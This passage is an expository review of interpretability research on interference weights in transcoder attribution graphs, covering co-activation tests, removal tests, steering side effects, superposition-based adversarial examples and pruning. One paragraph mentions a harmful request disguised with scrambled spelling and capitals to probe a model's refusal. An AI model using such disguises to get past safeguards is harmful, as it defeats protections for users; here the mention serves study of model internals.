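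Testing one weight at a time can still miss suppression. Suppose a second feature also contributes −6 on token A, which lowers the pre-activation to −7. Removing either source raises it only to −1, so the target stays off and neither weight appears to have an effect. Removing both raises it to 5, and the target fires. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from firing, but that search would miss this target too.

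Comparing prompts can help. Ameisen and colleagues paired prompts containing known and unknown names and looked for features active on at least one prompt in each pair. If a target feature fires for Batkin but not for Jordan, a researcher can collect all the features that are active on the Jordan prompt and have negative weights to the target, then remove their contributions together.

### Text that the sample lacked

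A positive connection may seem unused only because the sample was too small. Two features that co-activate once per 50 million tokens might never do so in a sample of 150 million, but a service that processes 10 billion tokens a day would use their connection about 200 times daily.

Searching a larger corpus for passages where the source fires is a more efficient check than sampling more random text, since the source is inactive on nearly all random text. Suppose the source fires 100 times in the original sample, and the target also fires 1% of the time when the source does. There is a 37% chance of seeing no co-activations in that sample. In 2,000 passages where the source fires, we would expect about 20.

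One can also write prompts that combine the two features' usual contexts. If one feature responds to chemical names and the other to legal citations, a court ruling about a chemical patent might activate both. Co-activation alone would not show that the connection matters, so one would then apply the counterfactual test to the new tokens. If the connection matters and its weight is positive, removing the source's contribution should weaken the target or switch it off.

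### Inputs that combine features in unusual ways

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. Most research on them concerns images, where the changes can be too small for a person to notice. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that such inputs might exploit superposition.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) explains how this could work. On ordinary inputs, the interference reaching a feature is usually small enough for a negative bias to block. An altered input can slightly activate many features that all push the same target feature in the same direction. The target's false activation then feeds into later layers, where the process can repeat.

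In the random baseline, choosing which features fire together could greatly increase interference. In 4,096 dimensions, 88 unrelated features active at a strength of 1 typically contribute about 0.15 to a target. If all 88 came from the few hundred features with accidental weights more than four standard deviations above zero, they would contribute at least 5.5, more than five times the average reading of a feature that is present. This is only an illustration, because an attacker controls the input rather than the features and may be unable to produce that combination.

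*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation on a task with a known correct answer. Each input contained numbers giving evidence for different classes, and the correct class had the largest total. The networks had to pass this evidence through fewer dimensions than there were classes. After altering an input, the researchers recalculated the correct class and counted the attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct one did not.

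The overlaps between class directions predict which alteration is most effective. To make the network choose class $k$ instead of class $j$, the evidence for any class $i$ should change roughly in proportion to

$$w_i \cdot (w_k - w_j),$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of class $i$. Without overlap, only the evidence for $j$ and $k$ would change. With overlap, evidence for unrelated classes changes too.

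A standard search for adversarial examples found almost exactly this pattern. With 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the alterations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the prediction. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the average was 0.92. Random directions had a similarity of about zero. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

Shared overlaps could also explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Between networks trained from different random seeds, 5% of attacks transferred when the training data allowed different arrangements of the class directions, and 98% transferred when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

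Stevinson and colleagues then studied vision transformers, which are transformers that process images. They added a narrow layer just before the output. One attack that made a network mistake a truck for a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship". In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, overlap predicted these side effects well when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) but poorly when it had 10 (0.16).

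These correlations describe the pattern of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed. The low correlation at 10 dimensions suggests that those attacks relied less on overlap between unrelated classes. The narrowest networks were also much less accurate on unaltered images, at 59% compared with 89% for the widest. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

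Gorton and Lewis looked for signs of interference in ResNet18, another image classifier. In its final stage, sparse autoencoders had an average of 126 active features on ordinary images and 351 on images altered by a multi-step attack. That is 2.8 times as many active features and almost eight times as many pairs, so some pairs may never occur on ordinary images. A simpler, one-step attack raised the average only to 128. The increase is consistent with interference, but an autoencoder may also need more features to describe an unfamiliar input, even if the classifier does not use them.

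For a language model, researchers can repeat the co-activation count on adversarial or other unusual prompts, then apply the counterfactual test to the connections that become active. The results may be incomplete because transcoders can reproduce the model poorly on such text. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a harmful request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words in the attribution graph were reconstruction errors, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

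### What robust training does to superposition

*Adversarial training* makes networks more robust by training them partly on altered inputs. If attacks exploit overlap, we might expect this training to reduce it. Gorton and Lewis found that it did in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. In the networks they compared in detail, the average overlap was about twice as large without adversarial training.

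Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, so they compared how well sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features could reconstruct the activations of different versions of the network. The more robust versions were easier to reconstruct, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They acknowledge that such proxies may not fully capture superposition.

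*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* offers an explanation based on a similar toy network, which had less superposition with adversarial training because it represented fewer features. The network's input had 30 strong features, with values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. Ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of these levels.

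The design makes this result more likely. Attacks could alter the input by up to 10% of the average length of the input vector. That limit was several times the highest value of any weak feature, so attacks could overwhelm the weak features. These features also contributed so little to the loss that dropping them barely increased it. Features in a real network may not divide so neatly into strong and weak.

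Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They measured each autoencoder feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation, then calculated an effective number of features:

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}.$$

Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$, which would be two effective features per neuron in a layer with two neurons. Adversarial training could raise this ratio while making the network more robust when tasks were simple and capacity was plentiful, but it lowered the ratio when tasks were complex or capacity was limited. This pattern appeared in several types of image classifier.

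The measure is ambiguous, because $F$ also rises when the same features share the activation more evenly. Even so, the result is evidence against the rule that less superposition means more robustness, and it means we can't assume a robust model will have fewer interference connections.

### Side effects of steering

Researchers often test what a feature does by *steering*, or setting its activation by hand while the model runs. Ameisen and colleagues often needed activations well above a feature's typical level to produce a clear effect. They suspect this is because their features capture only part of the mechanism. Activations this high can also push unrelated targets past their thresholds.

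For example, a source feature might have a weight of 0.2 to an unrelated target with a threshold of 1. At an activation of 3, the source contributes 0.6, which is too little to make the target fire on its own. If a researcher raises the activation to 30, the source contributes 6, which is enough.

The number of affected targets can rise quickly as the source's activation increases. Suppose a source has 10 million possible targets in later layers, and all vectors have length 1 and random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Each target has a threshold of 0.7 and no other input. At an activation of 5, the source would almost certainly activate none of them. At 10, it would activate about 37, and at 20, about 125,000.

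Negative steering has a different side effect: it can switch on unrelated targets through large negative weights between features that never occur together. Ameisen and colleagues often set a feature's activation to the opposite of its original value, or to a larger negative multiple, although JumpReLU features with positive thresholds never have negative activations on real text. A negative activation reverses the sign of every contribution, so a weight of −0.5 contributes −2 when the source's activation is 4 and +2 when it is −4.

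Steering is also weak evidence for a direct connection. If the experiment holds attention patterns fixed, its effect on a direct target largely follows from the virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues note that such experiments are nearly certain to confirm direct connections, and completely certain if they alter the model up to the target's layer. Steering is more informative about indirect effects. If feature A excites B, and B is supposed to excite C, the experiment tests whether changing A also changes C as predicted.

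Researchers can check whether a steering result reflects normal behaviour by gradually raising the source's activation, noting where the target first fires, and comparing that level with the source's highest activation on real text. If the target fires only above the source's natural range, the experiment shows that the connection exists but not that the model uses it. If the target fires within that range, repeating the test on real passages can show whether other inputs usually prevent it from firing.

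### Can we ignore interference connections?

Olah and colleagues argue in their 2025 note that interference weights are essentially noise. If every virtual weight could become a separate parameter, they would expect further training to remove most of the interference. (In practice, this might require a small penalty on weights, because imperfect features can make some interference slightly useful.)

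Olah and colleagues therefore think it quite likely that we can ignore these weights when studying *alignment*, which concerns whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. A weaker version of the claim is that interference matters much less than real weights. They are not fully convinced of the claim and say it needs serious scrutiny. They also suggest that the answer may determine whether global analysis is possible.

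The argument is fairly persuasive for ordinary inputs. A complex behaviour, such as consistently misleading users, probably requires many weights to work together, and accidental weights are unlikely to form such a mechanism by chance. The one-layer model of Turner and colleagues also supports the weaker claim. In their random sample of 7,765 weights, the helpful ones had a combined benefit about 13 times as large as the combined harm from the harmful ones. (This adds up the effects of removing each weight separately.)

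However, both the argument and this measurement concern data like the model's training text. Training does little to correct a weight that never affects the output on that data, so the weight may be harmful on other inputs. The robustness experiments show that overlap between features can cause errors when an input combines them in new ways. This is a good reason to keep interference connections in an analysis of what an attacker could make a model do.

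The experiments are weaker evidence about a model that nobody is attacking, because attackers search for combinations of features that ordinary users would rarely produce. They also involve toy networks and image classifiers, rather than unused connections between transcoder features in a language model. But a model can encounter new combinations without an attacker, for example when someone gives it a task unlike anything in its training. How often this activates interference connections strongly enough to change the model's behaviour is an open question, and it matters for alignment as well as robustness.

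Even if Olah and colleagues are right, their claim applies only to interference connections, not to all unused ones. A weight that suppresses a "can't answer" feature could be unused in every sample and still determine whether the model outputs "I don't know" or a made-up answer. Anyone who filters a graph by co-activation should keep the strongly negative weights until testing them individually and in groups.

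## Testing a connection by removing it

Removing a connection's weight and measuring the loss is a more direct test of whether the connection helps the model predict text. Co-activation counts show only whether two features ever fire together, and the counterfactual test shows only whether one of them changes the other. Olah and colleagues based one of their two formal definitions of interference on the removal test in 2025, and Turner and colleagues applied it to a trained transformer in 2026.

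### Two definitions of interference

The *difference definition* compares each virtual weight $V_{ij}$ with the ideal weight $W^*_{ij}$ that a network with room for everything would have. Interference is the gap between them:

$$I_{ij} = V_{ij} - W^*_{ij}.$$

The *removal definition* sets one weight to zero, leaves all the others alone and compares the losses:

$$\Delta L_{ij} = L(V \text{ with } V_{ij} = 0) - L(V).$$

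If the loss rises, the weight is real. If it falls or stays the same, the weight is interference.

A simplified case shows how the definitions can disagree. Suppose every other weight has its ideal value, and the loss grows with the square of the remaining weight's distance from its own ideal. Removing the weight then changes the loss in proportion to

$$(W^*)^2 - (V - W^*)^2 = V(2W^* - V),$$

so a positive weight passes the removal test as long as it is less than twice its ideal value.

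| Ideal weight | Actual weight | Difference | Change in loss on removal (relative units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.6 | −0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.16 |

Under the difference definition, every row has some interference. Under the removal definition, neither of the first two weights counts as interference, even though part of each is wrong. The third counts entirely as interference, even though the network needs a weight there. The removal definition can't identify the missing weight in the fourth row because there is nothing to remove.

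The designer of a toy network knows the ideal weights, but estimating them for a language model would require turning every virtual weight into a separate parameter and training the expanded network further. The largest 18L dictionary has about 47 trillion connections, which would take up 94 terabytes at two bytes each before any training began. The removal definition avoids the memory problem but needs a separate measurement for every weight. If each measurement used a million tokens, testing the whole graph would mean processing about 16 billion times as much text as training the CLT did.

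Further training might also find the wrong ideal. Olah and colleagues point out that it could change the features themselves, because the expanded network has spare capacity for new ones. It could also add useful weights that the original network never represented. The result would then describe a better network instead of the one under study. They suggest instead learning a mask that keeps or deletes each weight, with a small penalty for each weight kept. A mask cannot correct a weight's value, so in practice this moves the difference definition closer to the removal definition.

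*Matryoshka attribution* objects to testing weights one at a time because weights can interact when several are removed together. If two large weights cancel each other, removing either one does damage, so both look real even if the network would work just as well without the pair. The position inputs to the newline feature are close to this case. If two sources can each keep a target off on their own, removing either one leaves the target off, so both look like interference.

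### Cheap substitutes in a toy network

Since neither definition is affordable for a whole graph, Olah and colleagues compared four cheaper scores on their second toy network, the one with 128 features in 16 dimensions. For a source $s$ and a target $t$, with $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the data, the scores are:

- the raw virtual weight, $V_{st}$;
- *expected residual attribution* (ERA), the source's average contribution while the target is active, $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s]\, V_{st}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise;
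- *target-weighted expected residual attribution* (TWERA), which gives more importance to tokens where the target is strongly active, $\dfrac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$;
- co-activation frequency, $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}(a_s > 0)\,\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)]$, which ignores the weight.

TWERA is the score that improved the list of connections for the "Say a game name" feature.

The scores can rank the same connections quite differently. Suppose a target has an activation of 4 on 2% of tokens, 2/3 on another 3%, and zero on the rest. The table shows four possible sources.

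| Source | Weight | ERA | TWERA | Co-activation frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never active with the target | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation of 3 where the target is strong | 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 2% |
| Activation of 3 where the target is weak | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Activation of 20 on every token | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 5% |

Each score ranks a different source highest. ERA ranks the third source highest because it is active on more tokens, whereas TWERA ranks the second highest because it is active when the target is strongly active. TWERA's ranking is useful if weak activations are mostly noise.

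To judge the scores, Olah and colleagues treated a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They then plotted *precision*, the share of selected weights that are real, against *recall*, the share of real weights that the score selects.

Recall counts every real weight equally, though some matter far more than others. Suppose 20 real weights each raise the loss by 0.01 when removed, and 180 each raise it by 0.0002. A score that finds only the first 20 captures 85% of the total benefit, but its recall is 10%, compared with 90% for a score that finds only the other 180.

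Olah and colleagues therefore also plotted precision against the summed loss effects of the selected weights, and found the results much more promising. The easily computed scores were better at finding the weights with the largest effects on loss than at finding every weight above the cutoff. However, the sum adds the effects of removing each weight separately, so it doesn't show how well a network would work with only the selected weights.

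The toy network is also an odd place to test co-activation. Each input feature is active on 30% of examples, so most pairs have many chances to be active together, whereas most pairs in a large transcoder never are. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about large transcoders, where ERA and TWERA have the most obvious advantage because they set unused connections to zero.

*Matryoshka attribution* compared the same four scores with methods that need more compute, using its rebuilt version of the network. One of these, expected gradients, averages how the loss responds to a weight at random points between zero and the weight's actual value. The paper's own method learns a ranking of the weights. Each training step picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-ranked weights, measures the loss, and adjusts the ranking to lower that loss. This favors sets of weights that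 work well together.

Both methods did far better than the four scores that take little compute, whether the researchers checked them against the known ideal weights or against the results of removing weights one at a time. When weights were removed jointly, one version of the learned ranking reached a lower loss than the intact network by discarding harmful weights. But this version had to learn a number for each of 16,384 weights, so using it on a global graph with trillions of weights would bring back the memory problem.

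Scores that take little compute are still used for larger models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to "green". The highest-scoring targets by TWERA are mainly features for hexadecimal colour codes for one, and features for naming colours for the other. Inhibiting the colour-naming feature changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, while inhibiting the other did not.

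Anthropic then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, with a score of 0 for always putting the right one first and 0.5 for a random order. It scored 0.457 when it saw only text that activated each feature, and 0.381 when it also saw the features downstream of each candidate, ranked by TWERA. This modest improvement suggests that TWERA contains information about what features do. The test did not include a ranking by raw weight or by co-activation alone, so it is unclear which part of TWERA was responsible.

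### Expanding a one-layer transformer

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies the removal definition to a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons. Turner and colleagues trained the transformer on about 98 million tokens of real English text and code, then trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to stand in for the MLP.

Multiplying out the network's matrices gave an explicit weight for every pair of endpoints. The inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and the outputs are the same 4,096 tokens. The weights fall into six families.

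| Route | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input directly to output token | 21.0 million |
| Feature to output token | 16.8 million |
| Input directly to feature | 21.0 million |
| Input through an attention head to output token | 83.9 million |
| Input through an attention head to feature | 83.9 million |
| Pair of inputs to a head's attention score | 104.9 million |

The last three families have a separate set of weights for each head. Together, the six families make up the network's 331 million virtual weights.

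The expanded network gives exactly the same predictions as the original because Turner and colleagues add the transcoder's error in reproducing the MLP back on every token. They do not score this error, so the analysis leaves out whatever the transcoder failed to capture. They also note that several of the transcoder's features respond to more than one thing.

A weight's *effectiveness* is how much it changes the predictions. Its *helpfulness* measures whether it improves them, and is $\Delta L$ from the removal definition, averaged over tokens.

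### Helpfulness of a weight to an output token

For a weight that leads to an output token, both measures follow from the softmax formula. Let $g = a_s V_{sj}$ be the amount that the source adds to the logit of token $j$ at one position. The loss at that position is $-\ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of the correct next token $c$. This equals $\ln Z - z_c$, where $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{z_k}$ over the vocabulary.

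Removing the weight lowers $z_j$ by $g$, so one term in $Z$ shrinks from $e^{z_j}$ to $e^{z_j - g}$. Since $p_j = e^{z_j}/Z$, the ratio of the new sum to the old one is

$$r = 1 - p_j\,(1 - e^{-g}).$$

If $j$ is not the correct token, only $Z$ changes, and the loss changes by $\ln r$. If $j$ is correct, its own logit also falls, and the loss changes by $\ln r + g$. Helpfulness is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln r + g\,\mathbf{1}(j = c)\big].$$

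Suppose an output token has a probability of 0.001, is never correct, and receives a push of $g = 2$. Then

$$\ln\!\big(1 - 0.001 \times (1 - e^{-2})\big) = \ln(1 - 0.000865) \approx -0.000865.$$

Removing the weight lowers the loss on each such token by about 0.000865 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), so the weight is slightly harmful.

If the token were correct just once, removing the weight would raise the loss there by about 2 nats, over 2,000 times the reduction from removing it on an ordinary token. The weight therefore lowers the average loss only if its target is correct on more than about one in 2,300 of the tokens where the source is active, and raises it if the rate is lower.

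Estimating the sign of a weight's helpfulness therefore takes a lot of text. Suppose the token is correct once in 1,000 times, exactly as often as the model predicts. The weight is then helpful by 0.0011 nats on average, but that average combines many tiny losses with a few large gains. We would need about 12,000 tokens with the source active for the average to be two standard errors above zero. If the source is active on one token in 10,000, that requires about 124 million tokens of text. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens for each weight in their random samples.

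### Effectiveness of a weight to an output token

Effectiveness ignores which token is correct and measures only how far the probabilities move. Turner and colleagues start from the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Let $a$ list what the weight adds to every logit. The divergence between the predictions with and without the weight is

$$\mathbb{E}_p[a] + \ln \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-a}],$$

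where $\mathbb{E}_p$ is an average over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's probabilities. For small $a$, the logarithm is approximately $-\mathbb{E}_p[a] + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}_p(a)$, so the first terms cancel and leave half the variance. When the weight affects only token $j$, the variance is $g^2 p_j(1 - p_j)$. Averaging over the data gives

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, V_{sj}^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[a_s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big].$$

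In the worked case, this gives 0.0020 per token, while the exact divergence is 0.0011. The approximation is poor for a push as large as 2, but only about 3% too high for a push of 0.1. The measure is mainly used to rank weights that differ by many orders of magnitude, so an error of less than a factor of two probably matters little.

Because the weight appears outside the average in the formula, a single pass over the text can collect the averages for all pairs of sources and output tokens. Multiplying each average by $V_{sj}^2/2$ then gives every score. For a weight into a feature, Turner and colleagues use the counterfactual test to find the change in the feature's activation, then estimate how much that change shifts the output probabilities. Weights that set attention scores need further approximations, including the assumption that no feature switches on or off.

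Comparing the two formulas helps explain why effective weights might tend to be helpful. If token $j$ is correct exactly as often as the model predicts, the average rise in loss on removal is $p_j g + \ln r$, which is the exact divergence and is never negative. A weight can therefore be harmful only if the predictions are wrong in a particular way. For example, a positive weight can be harmful only if the token it leads to is correct when the source is active less often than the model predicts.

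If training could set each direct weight from an input token to an output token independently, it would adjust the weight until the output token's average probability after that input matched how often the token really follows it. No such weight would then be harmful. In the actual network, changing one weight also changes many others that share the 256 dimensions, so training has to leave some mismatches between these probabilities and the real frequencies.

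### Three examples

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is a clear example of such a mismatch. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so the second term of the helpfulness formula is always zero and the first is always negative. The weight can therefore only be harmful. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size removes "utions" from the top of the list. "T" then ranks first and "E", the correct next token in ACETYLCHOLINE, ranks second. The other leading continuations are also in capitals and could plausibly follow "IN". This example is especially strong evidence because both ends of the weight are tokens, so a badly extracted feature can't explain the result.

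The sizes of these weights do little to show how widely their effectiveness varies. For "IN", a typical weight is about a third as large as the largest one, whereas a typical effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the highest. The effectiveness scores span ten orders of magnitude without an obvious gap, so any cutoff between "effective" and "ineffective" is a matter of choice.

Ranking by effectiveness works less well for the feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words. It lowers the rank of the misleading weights that connect the feature to Arabic-script tokens, and most of the weights at the very top are helpful. But the feature's most harmful weights are still mixed in with helpful ones among the effective weights. A harmful weight can be highly effective if its target is a plausible token whose probability the model already overestimates.

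A third example is a feature for Chinese text. Its largest positive weights are to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, which the model often has to write one byte at a time. Its strongest negative weights are to tokens from European languages, such as " European" and " fran". The large positive weights are helpful, and ranking by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

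Large virtual weights are therefore sometimes the useful ones. Turner and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate particular points and do not estimate how often each of the three patterns occurs, so the wider samples are better evidence about the network as a whole.

### Helpful and harmful weights across the network

Turner and colleagues drew one sample of 1,111 weights from the six families. A simple random sample would almost certainly have missed all of the thousand most effective weights out of 331 million, so they sampled evenly on a logarithmic scale of rank. A sampled weight was about as likely to rank between 100 and 1,000 as between 1 million and 10 million.

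Among the least effective weights, helpfulness was necessarily close to zero. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, and the most effective weights were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Raw size showed a similar gap in only some families.

Effectiveness is therefore a good way to find a short list of weights that the network relies on. It is much less useful for judging weights in the middle of the range, whose helpfulness has to be measured directly. The first sample also cannot be used to estimate what share of all weights are helpful, because it deliberately and heavily oversamples the most effective ones.

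Turner and colleagues drew 7,765 weights at random. For 47.6% of them, removal raised the loss on average, making the predictions worse. About 13% had no measured effect, and removing the remaining 40% or so lowered the loss on average.

The 47.6% figure overstates how many weights are clearly useful. If a weight has almost no real effect, random variation in the text will give it a positive average about half the time. Turner and colleagues therefore also counted only the weights whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The helpful share was still tens of percent, far too large to be due to chance. Extrapolated to the whole network, that share is tens of millions of helpful weights, many more than the original 2.9 million parameters.

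Most of these weights contribute very little. The trained network's loss is about 4.94 nats lower than that of a model that gives every token the same probability. Divided equally among all 331 million weights, this improvement is 0.000000015 nats per weight. With a billion tokens, the researchers could detect some effects too small to matter in practice.

The benefit is also concentrated in a small share of the weights. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of all weights would account for 90% of the total benefit, and the most helpful 13.6% for 99%. These figures add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so they don't show how the network would perform with the rest deleted.

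The proportions may not carry over to other models, because the network is tiny and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Longer training might remove some harmful weights or pack more useful ones into the same space. A larger residual stream would reduce the typical overlap between two directions, but a larger model would also have more features to fit into it.

### Applying the test to two features

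The one-layer transformer has no weights between features, and the worked examples mostly concern weights to output tokens, where the effect on the loss is easiest to calculate. Weights into features or attention scores were generally less effective and less helpful, though Turner and colleagues found the same broad relationship between size, effectiveness and helpfulness. The study shows that large interference weights exist in a trained transformer, but it doesn't directly test the unused connections in a CLT.

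One could test such a connection as follows:

1. Apply the counterfactual test to tokens on which the source feature is active.
2. Carry any change in the target through the rest of the model and record the change in loss.
3. Average the changes, counting zero for every token where the source is inactive, and compute a confidence interval.

The second step is much harder in a deep model. No single parameter of the original network corresponds to a virtual weight, so the experiment has to change the target's input within the replacement model. A change in a feature goes straight to the output in the one-layer network, but in a CLT it passes through further layers, where the replacement model's behaviour increasingly differs from the original's.

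The test also adds nothing for unused positive connections, because their measured effect on the sample is always zero. Such a weight is interference on that text under the removal definition, but the co-activation count already showed this. A different corpus could change both results.

The removal test is more useful for negative weights and for connections between features that do fire together. It can also check a score that takes less compute before someone relies on that score for a whole graph. Olah and colleagues expect that researchers could measure how a small number of weights in a real model truly affect the loss, and use those measurements as a baseline. The sample should cover the score's whole range, including weights that it sets to zero. Otherwise the check would leave out the suppressing connections that ERA and TWERA fail to detect.

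## Filtering a graph, or training one with fewer connections

Removal tests take too much compute to run on every connection, so making a global graph readable requires a faster way to discard most of them. One can filter an existing graph, or train the transcoder or the language model to have fewer connections. Most filters need at most one pass over a few hundred million tokens of text. Training takes more compute. Anthropic estimated that training even an ordinary CLT with 2 million features, for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU.

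### Keep only the features from one domain

The filter that takes the least compute discards features rather than individual connections. It keeps only the features that fire on enough prompts from one domain, and the weights among those features.

For addition, Anthropic's researchers kept only the features in their CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99. They also published an interactive graph of the 2,931 features prominent on two-digit addition in 18L. Most connections in the restricted graph made sense, perhaps partly because a small set of features has few large accidental weights.

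Addition also makes features easy to label. The researchers could draw each feature's activity as a grid with one cell for every addition problem, instead of guessing its meaning from passages of text. Using text alone, they had labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. A wrong label can make a real connection look like noise.

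The graph showed a calculation in stages. Some features detect one of the two numbers. They feed "lookup table" features, which detect combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and these feed features for the sum. The middle stage has to exist. If a feature takes its input directly from the two numbers $x$ and $y$, its pre-activation has the form $u(x,y) = g(x) + h(y) + b$, so

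$$u(1,4) + u(2,3) = u(1,3) + u(2,4).$$

If the feature fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above its threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature would then also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it could not represent "the sum is 5". The connections in the graph match a structure the arithmetic requires, which is better evidence than labels that look related.

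Restricting the graph doesn't remove every unused connection. A feature for a first number ending in 6 and one for a first number ending in 7 both belong to the domain, but no prompt activates both. The filter also drops any feature that other features suppress on every prompt. Few subjects have a complete list of prompts. Outside arithmetic, the researchers found that general features for harmful requests take input from features for particular kinds of harm, but still found most global connections difficult to understand.

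### Weight the connections by co-activation

TWERA ranks connections across all kinds of text by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how the two features fire together. It moves some extremely small weights up the ranking. It also gives a score of zero to any weight that always keeps its target feature from firing, so the most negative weights need separate tests.

Despite its faults, TWERA may be the most practical option for a large model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that effectiveness, a score that takes more compute, gave quite similar results to a version of expected attribution. But that version used the counterfactual test for weights into features, so the similarity does not extend to how plain TWERA treats suppression. Turner and colleagues think choosing better units would help more than refining these scores.

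### Keep the outliers and run the model

WeightLens, the method that describes features from their outlying weights, works through a model layer by layer and collects tokens that might activate each feature. Some are tokens whose embeddings have outlying weights to the feature. Others are tokens it has already found for earlier features with outlying weights to this one. It then runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only those that activate the feature.

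Golimblevskaia and colleagues obtained validated WeightLens descriptions for 58.8% of the features in transcoders for GPT-2 Small, 32.7% for Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. For about 250 features per layer, they compared these descriptions with ones that a language model had written after seeing text that activates the feature. The WeightLens descriptions were generally at least as good for prompting another language model to write text that would activate the feature, but they were worse at covering everything the feature responds to.

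The method misses features that respond to a token only in certain contexts. Few features in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B had validated descriptions, because most features in that layer respond to very specific patterns, and just six are active on an average token. A missing description is therefore not evidence that a feature's connections are interference. Descriptions based on activating text also did poorly on the features that WeightLens could not describe.

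A forward pass on a suggested token also doesn't show whether the connection that suggested it made the later feature fire. Suppose an outlying weight from a feature for "plots" suggests that token for a later feature, and the later feature does fire on "plots". It might have fired because of its direct weight from the token's embedding, or because of a different feature, while the outlying connection added almost nothing. To check the connection, one can record the "plots" feature's activation on the same forward pass, subtract its contribution from the later feature's input and see whether the later feature's activation changes.

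### Prune by effectiveness

Turner and colleagues ranked all 331 million virtual weights of their one-layer transformer by effectiveness, an estimate of how much each weight affects the output probabilities. They then deleted the weights, starting with the lowest-ranked, and measured the loss on text not used for training.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
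| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

A rise of 0.07 nats means the typical probability of the correct next token falls by about 7%. That is a modest drop for deleting 85% of the weights without retraining. But the pruned version still has 17 times as many weights as the original transformer, which has only 2.9 million parameters. When the researchers kept only 1% of the weights, about as many as the transformer has parameters, the loss was much worse.

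Pruning by size did worse than pruning by effectiveness at every level tested. When Turner and colleagues repeated the experiment on each family of weights separately, pruning by effectiveness did better in every case except the negative weights from features to output tokens. It can also retain suppressing weights that TWERA would discard.

Pruning can also make a single feature or token easier to interpret. One can remove the weights whose effectiveness falls below a threshold and sort the rest by size. For "IN", this left only continuations in capitals.

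The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed in deeper models, where one has to follow a change in a target feature through all the remaining layers. Turner and colleagues say that the score does not scale well to frontier models, except perhaps for weights that connect directly to output tokens.

The pruned graph is also only a description of the transformer. No edit to the transformer's parameters would delete just one virtual weight, so an analyst can't turn the pruned graph into a smaller model with the original architecture.

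### Why the graph stays dense

A better score would probably not solve the problem. Tens of percent of the weights help a little, so deleting any of them should make the predictions slightly worse.

Fewer weights are needed if a small loss is acceptable. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take about 8 million weights (2.4% of them), and keeping 99% would take about 45 million. Even the smaller set is nearly three times the size of the original transformer, and finding it would require measuring how much every weight helps.

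Turner and colleagues suspect that the graph is dense because its units are wrong. The same computation can need many connections with one set of units and very few with another. Suppose 1,000 tokens end words, another 1,000 begin new words, and each of the first group makes each of the second more likely by the same amount. A graph of tokens needs 1 million weights to express this. With a unit for "a word has just ended", the graph would need only 1,000 weights into that unit and 1,000 out of it. All of the million weights would pass a removal test, so filtering them could not produce the smaller graph.

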